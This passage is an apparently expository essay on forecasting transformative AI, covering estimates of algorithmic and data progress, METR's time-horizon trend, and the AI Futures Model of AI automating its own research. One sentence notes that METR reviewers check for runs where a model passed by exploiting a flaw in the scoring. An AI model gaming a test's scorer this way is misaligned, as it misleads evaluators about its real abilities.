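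The measured rate of progress depends just as much on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose developers add mixture-of-experts to a modern Transformer and then train larger models every year without inventing anything else. Their algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. If the gain from mixture-of-experts is constant, they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so that comparison shows no further improvement after the first gain. A forecaster who starts from GPT-3, which was already a Transformer, should therefore not count the gain over LSTMs again.

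### Better data

The other explanation is that developers have found better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that forecasters use "algorithmic progress" to mean any progress that compute does not explain, and that much of this progress comes from data.

Patel and Han tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. They trained models with combinations of recipe and data, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the oldest data with the newest cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while replacing the oldest recipe with the newest cut it by a factor of only 3.7. The 2019 data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas a trained classifier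 had picked the 2025 data from a much larger collection, choosing the text most likely to help.

The two gains multiply to about 44 times. But when Patel and Han changed both at once, they measured a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. The combined gain was also much smaller than the product in the ablations. Patel and Han describe the effects of data and recipe as mostly independent, but they base this on benchmark scores, not compute savings.

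Better data may also matter less for large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small network has little spare capacity, so its developers must choose its training data carefully, while a large one can absorb plenty of mediocre text without much harm. Forethought cites a study that found it is best not to filter the data when there is enough compute. However, the study left out text that experts write for developers and text that other models generate, and AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data.

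### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls after someone has first reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives one such estimate. It uses a range of scores on a standard index of benchmarks and tracks how the smallest amount of compute that had been enough to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across these scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The paper's final estimate, which also takes other evidence into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

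A critic objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute to make up for weaker algorithms. If a more efficient developer matches such a model soon afterwards, the method measures very fast progress even if nobody invented anything in between. When the researcher repeated the analysis without those two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the critic withdrew that objection.

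He still thought the method unreliable, because the separate levels gave rates from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks. These are good reasons to prefer the median to the average.

Even a correct figure for catching up with existing models would be the wrong one for forecasting transformative AI. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took 3% of its training compute. But someone had to train the larger model first. Distillation can't produce the first transformative system because, as Ho points out, it reduces the compute needed to reach a known level of capability without giving access to a higher one.

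### Byrnes's five categories

Byrnes argues that estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much partly because people use the term for five different things. He says he is not an expert and wrote his essay quickly, but his categories are useful for seeing which kinds of progress save compute.

- Changes to the core learning method, such as network design. Apart from the Transformer itself and the corrected ratio of text to parameters, he thinks these have saved a factor of perhaps 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year.
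- Changes that allow a model to read longer texts.
- Optimisations for particular hardware, which let chips do the same arithmetic faster. These have a ceiling, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip.
- Better data, including text that experts write and text that stronger models generate.
- Changes that are hard to describe as efficiency at all, such as training from human feedback, long reasoning, tools, and the ability to handle images.

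Changes to the core method and better data mostly reduce the compute needed to reach a known level of performance, and handling longer texts removes an obstacle. If any of these changes supplied a missing ability, it is probably in the last category, which the published growth rates mostly leave out. Some of that category's effect can still be measured. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that reasoning models were as large an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks, and Ho puts the gain at roughly tenfold. On those tests, one can describe long reasoning as a saving in training compute, though the models then use much more compute to answer each question.

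Byrnes also suspects that some people count the same progress twice. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60% of the time. It buys more chips, which are harder to coordinate, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then find a way to bring it back to 60%. They may call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who assumed the new chips would run at 60% has already counted it as added computing power. Byrnes thinks this may have affected the 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. He does not know what Amodei counted, and he admits that it feels odd to correct someone who knows far more than he does about training language models.

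As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a 600-fold fall. He suggests that it might break down like this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (core learning method) × 2.5 (optimisations) × 8 (better data) = 600

Excluding hardware, the improvement is a factor of 100, or about 1.9 times a year. The optimisations make each operation cheaper but do not reduce the number of operations, so FLOP fall only by a factor of 5 × 8, or 40, which is 1.7 times a year. These factors are guesses that Byrnes chose to fit a known total, so they show that his view is consistent with the fall in cost, but other combinations would fit equally well. GPT-2 was also a small model, so the comparison would miss gains that appear only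 in larger ones.

### How far AI has come since 2020

These estimates show roughly where AI stands on Kokotajlo's scale. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, GPT-3's training run took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about three times the 10^23 he uses. That is about 11.5 orders of magnitude below 10^35.

The largest training run listed in a July 2026 summary by Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4 from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 3.2 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used about five years earlier. Companies rarely publish these figures any more, and Epoch AI marks some of its estimates for closed models as speculative.

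Unofficial estimates for 2026 are somewhat higher. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that Anthropic's Mythos took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to train. About 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can together perform 4 × 10^20 low-precision operations a second, and would reach that total in three months at 40% of that speed. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives the same figure. If that figure is right, physical compute has grown by 3.6 orders of magnitude since GPT-3, so the newer estimates add only 0.4 orders of magnitude.

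The contribution of algorithms is much less certain. For the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, the table shows three different estimates of it, each added to the 3.2 orders of magnitude from physical compute.

| Algorithmic progress | Orders of magnitude from algorithms | Total since GPT-3 | Left to 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold in all (Byrnes) | 1.0 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| 3 times a year | 2.4 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
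| 10 times a year (Ho's best guess) | 5.0 | 8.2 | 3.3 |

Byrnes's tenfold gain covers the years since 2018 and leaves out the corrected ratio of text to parameters. The two differences roughly cancel out, but he would add the gain from better data. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the gains also multiply to about 10 if one starts from a Transformer, which leaves out the factor of 352 for replacing LSTMs. The bottom row is probably too high, because Ho thinks progress may have sped up recently, and his figure includes training methods that did not exist in 2020.

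Since nobody has trained a transformative system yet, the progress since GPT-3 is slight evidence against Kokotajlo's view. Suppose someone gave an 80% chance that twelve orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3 would be enough and a 40% chance that six would, with the probability spread evenly within each range. If 5.6 have passed without success, they must rule out the roughly 37 percentage points they had assigned to that range. Of the remaining 63 points, 43 are below twelve orders of magnitude, so their 80% falls to 68%. The other two rows of the table give 72% and 56%. The 56% comes from the most generous view of algorithmic progress, which leaves about 25 points below twelve orders of magnitude and 20 above.

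The great improvement in AI since 2020 does not confirm his view either, because developers changed their methods as they added compute. Nobody has used GPT-3's recipe to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so we don't know how much of the improvement would have come from compute alone. Ho notes that historical data cannot settle such questions, because the data cover only what developers actually trained.

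The answer would also depend on how strictly developers followed the recipe. In 2020, Kaplan and others advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. By a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, this advice would waste compute by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 270 at the scale of Grok 4, and about 3.6 million at 10^35 FLOP. A developer who followed the advice exactly with 10^35 FLOP would therefore do no better than one who used the corrected ratio of model size to text with about 3 × 10^28 FLOP.

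No one should trust a formula that far outside the data, but the example shows how much can depend on a single mistake. It also shows that more compute can help find such mistakes. Byrnes suggests that researchers didn't find this one until 2022 partly because it made little difference before training runs became very large, and partly because finding it required many expensive runs. Researchers in Kokotajlo's scenario would probably have noticed it early.

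The largest training run may not produce the best model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but people did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some suspected that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. We would expect this result if better algorithms mainly save compute, but it doesn't show whether any of them provided an ability that more compute could not.

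Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the most plausible candidate for such an ability, but it may depend on scale. The model learns from its successful attempts, so it must already succeed some of the time. Forethought cites evidence that the method works badly on models below a certain size and that small models stop improving much sooner than large ones. GPT-2 might have gained almost nothing from this training. If so, researchers could have tried the right method on the models of 2019 and concluded that it did not work.

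## Arguments that extend measured trends in ability

Since nobody knows how much compute a transformative system would need, some forecasters leave compute out of the calculation and extend a trend in what AI systems can do. The argument has three premises:

1. Some ability has grown at a roughly steady rate for several years.
2. It will keep growing at that rate for long enough.
3. A stated level of that ability is enough for transformative AI, or for an earlier step that would soon lead to it, such as automating AI research.

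Good measurements can establish whether the ability has grown steadily. Whether it will keep growing depends on what caused the growth, and whether the stated level would be enough for transformative AI depends on how closely the test resembles the work AI would have to do.

Most of these arguments now rely on METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Futures Project uses time horizons as an input to its forecasting model and has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which quotes this assessment, argues that the test provides almost no basis for such extrapolation.

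### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI agents. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.

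Each model then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half.

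A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not its chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them at the same time.

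The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

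All but the last come from estimates that METR (2026) published in January, before it corrected a statistical mistake in March. Those estimates give a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024.

These rates depend partly on which tasks METR uses. Its previous set of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. The newer set of 228 tasks gives a steeper trend because it lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%.

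In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at about 16 hours and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with the tasks it had. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used an expanded suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

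### From a week to a month

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI could automate much of AI research once it can do tasks that take a person a working month. At 2,000 working hours a year, a month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings from 16 hours is

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4

From a working week of 40 hours, it is only about 2.1. The table shows how long each would take.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours | From 40 hours |
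|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 6 months |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 14 months |

Counting from May 2026, when METR added the 16-hour figure, the trend reaches a month-long horizon between early 2027 and spring 2028. A horizon of a working year is twelve times as long, but reaching it takes only 3.6 more doublings, or about 14 months at a doubling time of four months. People who accept the trend can therefore disagree a lot about how long a horizon is needed and still all have short timelines.

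In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but she guessed 24, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than 40. Less than two months later, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. If the report of a working week is right, the horizon had reached the upper end of her range by November.

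The record is good evidence that the trend has not slowed, but not that it will continue. METR prefers an exponential curve partly because the horizon shows no sign of levelling off. It also notes that an S-shaped curve looks exponential early on, so small changes in the data would give very different estimates of where such a curve flattens. A slowdown could therefore begin without any earlier sign in the data.

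### Benchmarks plus gaps

A time horizon measures only the abilities that METR's tasks test. Forecasters who use the "benchmarks plus gaps" argument try to account for what is missing. They first extend the trend on a benchmark to the point where models saturate it, which means scoring too close to the top for the benchmark to show further progress. They then list what would still separate those models from the real goal and add time for each gap.

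One forecaster who made this argument in 2025 chose as the goal AI that would make algorithmic progress about five times faster. The benchmark was RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks that METR also uses in its own suite. The forecaster gave a 50% chance that models would saturate it by the end of 2025, and then considered four main gaps:

- Real projects take longer than the tasks in the benchmark.
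- They give worse feedback on whether the work is going well.
- They involve much larger bodies of existing code.
- AI would have to become much cheaper or faster than people to speed up research that much.

The forecaster estimated how long these gaps would take to cross by starting from the pace of progress in 2024, then adjusting for growth in compute and for the help AI would give researchers. The forecaster thought it quite plausible that AI would reach the goal by the end of 2028, with AGI perhaps a year later, but was very unsure how long the gaps would take to cross and called this the most important part of the argument.

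A critic replied that this method will tend to underestimate the gaps. Developers improve what they can measure, and anything they can measure well soon becomes a benchmark. The remaining gaps are in abilities that are hard to measure, so progress on them should be slower than on benchmarks. The critic worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would have beaten him in a programming contest, but he did not think it could do his job unaided for even an hour. It seemed to lack something like judgement about what matters in a messy situation, which is hard to test.

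Another critic said that RE-Bench tasks do not require new concepts. If reaching transformative AI does require them, a model could score perfectly on RE-Bench and still be unable to do the necessary research. The forecaster answered that the method estimates a general pace of research and leaves open whether a new paradigm is needed, but agreed that the method is weaker if almost all important progress comes from new paradigms.

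In its November update, METR tested some of these neglected abilities. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the article also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two judgments are hard to reconcile unless a design could pass METR's bar without being useful in practice.

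The rise over a year suggests that judgement improves, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a growth rate. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Until someone establishes them, the estimate for the gaps will depend mostly on the forecaster's opinion.

### What the trend assumes about algorithms

METR's trend covers models that developers built in quite different ways, from GPT-4 to the later reasoning models. A forecaster who extends the trend is therefore assuming that developers will keep adding compute and inventing new methods at a similar combined pace, not that today's methods are enough.

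Someone who thinks an essential idea is missing can accept the forecast if they expect researchers to find that idea in time. If the forecast comes true, that will not prove that the methods of 2026 were enough.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how much one such change, the arrival of reasoning models, can affect a trend. Epoch's researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures, mostly with data since 2023, and repeatedly tested how well curves fitted to earlier data predicted the next six months. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best predicted those three measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress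 two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, based on a set of machine learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not focused reinforcement learning on that sort of work. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

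One can roughly estimate what the trend would have been without this invention. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not use reasoning. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles about every 4 months with reasoning models and every 10 months without them. At the slower rate, the 3.4 doublings from 16 hours to a working month would take almost three years. The true gap may be smaller, because developers put less effort into models without reasoning once they had something better.

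The faster rate may also have a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates that the horizon is growing about tenfold a year and suggests a median of three years to AGI. But it expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Developers can raise reinforcement learning's share quickly only while it is small, as with AI's share of the world's chips. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months in November shows no slowdown yet.

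Several large increases in compute have not produced sudden leaps in ability. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, noted this in August 2025 and gave less weight to very short timelines as a result. Scores on Epoch's index are consistent with his account. OpenAI's expensive GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 in February 2025, five points below the company's reasoning model o1 from two months before. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run of that year, scored 146.9, slightly below OpenAI's o3-pro from the previous month. This is evidence against a leap from the next big training run, but it is compatible with steady growth, since the best score kept rising through that period.

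In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds that the horizon does not show what caused an improvement. He thinks much of the recent progress came from combining models with conventional software, such as code interpreters and programs that check the model's work, rather than from making the models larger. If he is right, a forecaster who attributes the whole trend to compute will misjudge how long it can last. The forecast could still be right if developers have many more such combinations to try.

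### Few long tasks, and a low pass mark

METR's January suite had only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real.

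The noise affects estimates for the newest models much more than the long-run trend. The range for Opus 4.6, from 5 hours to 66, spans 3.7 doublings, which is more than a year at a doubling time of four months, so that estimate alone is too uncertain to support a forecast date. But even the low end of the range is about 90 times GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes. The longer tasks in METR's November update should help, though it is expensive to measure how long people take on tasks that last weeks, and estimates of those times could be badly wrong.

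Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR says its testers have about five years of relevant experience on average and that most attended highly ranked universities. If the testers all took twice as long as typical experts, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The bias would distort the doubling time only if it varied with task length.

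Marcus objects mainly to the 50% pass mark, because a system that fails half the time is not reliable. According to Naam, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Requiring 80% success therefore adds two doublings, or eight months if horizons double every four months. METR finds that horizons grow at similar rates at both levels, so on its data the stricter standard delays the forecast without changing its slope.

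Requiring much higher reliability would mean a longer delay. A 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours imply β = 1 in METR's curve, which puts the 99% horizon at 16 hours divided by 99, or about 10 minutes. At four months per doubling, the 99% horizon would lag more than two years behind the 50% one. METR has not measured the 99% horizon, because that would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. Jobs also differ in how much reliability they need. A researcher can discard a failed experiment if the failure is easy to spot, but an undetected mistake early in a month-long project can waste everything that follows.

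### Whether the charts describe real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they have clear instructions, don't require cooperation with other people, and let a program score the work. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. It compares the times it records for humans to those of a new hire, who lacks the background knowledge of someone already working on the project.

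The trend also seems to exist outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, using less reliable data. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field with a horizon a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or more than two years at a doubling time of four months. This lag matters more for definitions of transformative AI that require automating most jobs than for those that require automating only research.

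Naam's objection from November 2026 is harder to answer, because he uses data on AI research itself. OpenAI and Google have published how often their agents succeed at tasks from their own staff. At 80% success, Naam finds a horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates from the capabilities index are 41 and 33 times longer, or about six and nine hours. An expert who knows a project may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, but that explains only part of the gap.

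A constant gap would only delay the forecast. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which would take 20 months if the horizon on real work also doubles every four months. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because he finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's own figures are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. If one treats these tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fits METR's kind of curve to the results, the 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. That is a doubling every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend.

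On the same two curves, the 80% horizon is about 13 minutes for March and 16 for October. The calculation is rough because it uses only two points and extends them to much shorter tasks, but it agrees with Naam's figure and with his claim of slow growth. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks while still failing a fair number of short ones. If so, task length is a poor guide to what they can do, and the type of work may matter more. In October they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

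Staff may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress at any given task length, whereas METR tests every model on a fixed set of tasks. Still, the internal data are closer to the work that forecasters expect AI to take over. They support a fast trend for agents whose work people check, and a much slower one for agents that can work unsupervised.

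## Arguments from AI doing AI research

Automating AI research matters more for short timelines than automating any other work, because a system that can do AI research could design its own successors. Current methods could then lead to transformative AI without reaching it themselves, as long as they produce systems that can find whatever algorithms are missing.

Kokotajlo argues this way in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model he published with Eli Lifland and others. He finds it plausible that current systems can't keep learning after training as people do, and that they need far more data than people do. But he thinks much larger versions of today's systems, trained on longer and more varied tasks, could automate almost all AI research despite these weaknesses. For instance, a company could make up for slow learning by collecting the experience of every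 copy it has deployed. He expects the missing advances to follow soon after research speeds up.

The argument has three premises:

1. Developers can build systems that do AI research with methods close to today's.
2. AI research is short of skilled labour more than it is short of computing power for experiments.
3. Returns to research do not shrink too fast. Ideas get harder to find, and the extra research that better AI provides must make up for this.

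### How the AI Futures Model works

The model measures progress in effective compute and first forecasts when AI companies will have an *automated coder*. This milestone is reached once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A forecaster chooses the METR time horizon that an automated coder would need, then extends METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute a model needs to reach that horizon.

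Nobody knows what horizon to choose. Kokotajlo's median estimate was three years of human work at 80% success, while Lifland's was about 125 years. The gap is more than five doublings, or nearly two years at four months per doubling.

The forecasters also adjust the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, which pushes the date back, and for help from AI, which brings it forward. They further assume that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before. They reason that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches.

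A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's post replied that an AI with a horizon of about ten years could surpass any programmer, since few people do more programming than that in a career. Its horizon could then keep growing exponentially and stay finite. Kokotajlo accepted this as a reasonable alternative if one also lowers the horizon an automated coder needs. With his other settings unchanged, a plain exponential delays the automated coder's predicted arrival by five years, to 2034.

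The next stage concerns *research taste*, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model assumes that AI's research taste improves with effective compute, and that AI replaces human researchers as it overtakes them. It ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human and which makes all human researchers obsolete. Two formulas then connect research to better software:

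research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

S is software efficiency, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the second formula by S gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is S^(−β) × research effort. If β were 0.5, quadrupling efficiency would halve the growth rate from a given amount of effort.

Better software increases effective compute, which improves AI's coding and research taste, which increases research effort. The forecasters test whether this feedback would accelerate once AI does all the research, if only research taste improved. In the median case it would not, because each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of their simulations, the doublings get shorter. If each took 70% as long as the one before, doublings could continue until some other limit intervened, and all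 of them together would take no more than about 3.3 times as long as the first. The full model also includes growth in compute, so AI can keep improving quickly even when better taste alone would not be enough.

### The forecasts and why they moved

The December 2025 model gave later dates than the one the group had used for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario. With Lifland's settings, the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point. The older model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated the early speed-up. Projecting slower growth in compute and staff, counting the compute that experiments need, and updating parameter estimates each added about a year.

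Most of the change came from correcting the model, and only a little from new evidence about AI, which is a reason to expect further corrections. To allow for these and for shortages of data, Lifland moved his own median from the model's late 2030 to 2032, with a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085.

Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time the main reason was new evidence. METR's revised task suite showed a faster trend, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, stayed on it. The forecasters shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would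 need from three years to one. Both forecasters' medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier.

In the summer of 2026 they made a smaller change in the same direction and began to rely less on time horizons. Their preferred measure became coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The number of doublings needed is

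log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2

That takes 21 months, until spring 2028. If present uplift were only 1.04, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the process would take almost nine doublings and end in spring 2030. The date is therefore less sensitive to present uplift than one might expect, but the doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees. A third forecaster on the team gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. All these dates assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, so pauses or regulation would delay them.

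### Whether AI can do the research

Most figures on how much AI speeds up research inside the leading laboratories come from the laboratories themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports one such figure. Anthropic also says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though people supervised the work and the figures are based on ratings by the company's own models. OpenAI said in September, based on its own measurements, that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction.

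Such figures can rise quickly while research speeds up much less. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In a survey, however, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive.

AI can speed up coding a lot while speeding up research as a whole much less. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.6 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the pace. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has run into it, since people now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it.

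Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on the parts of research that go beyond coding. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments to write its own paper. The original authors then graded the result as if reviewing it for a conference.

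One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents lacked judgement. They proposed sensible hypotheses, much like those the original authors had started with, and then dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. In a repeat of one test, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same ways.

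Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also say that nobody knows how much progress at the frontier depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving something measurable. But finding a missing idea would require open-ended research. Preliminary results from another group, P-Zero Research, are more favourable to AI. In them, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, though only on tasks with verifiable answers.

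Agents do better when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several tests in which agents beat human experts, for instance at making a small language model train faster. In July 2026, METR got more modest results on a similar problem, the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

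METR proposed a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement, based on interviews with two contestants and a language model's estimates of the work behind each entry. It then let agents spend up to $10,000 per run, starting from the March 2026 record.

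GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when retested, so their horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, which gave them horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. METR values all the human work on the contest at roughly $250,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

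The dollar figures are rough. If people need only $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR also tested only agents working alone, and a person working with one might do much better than either.

### Whether experiments would hold the research back

A company with a million automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, and an experiment uses as many chips when an AI designs it as when a person does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That shows how much compute researchers use, but not how well they could do with less compute and more time to think. An earlier attempt to estimate this from the relative prices of labour and compute was inconclusive.

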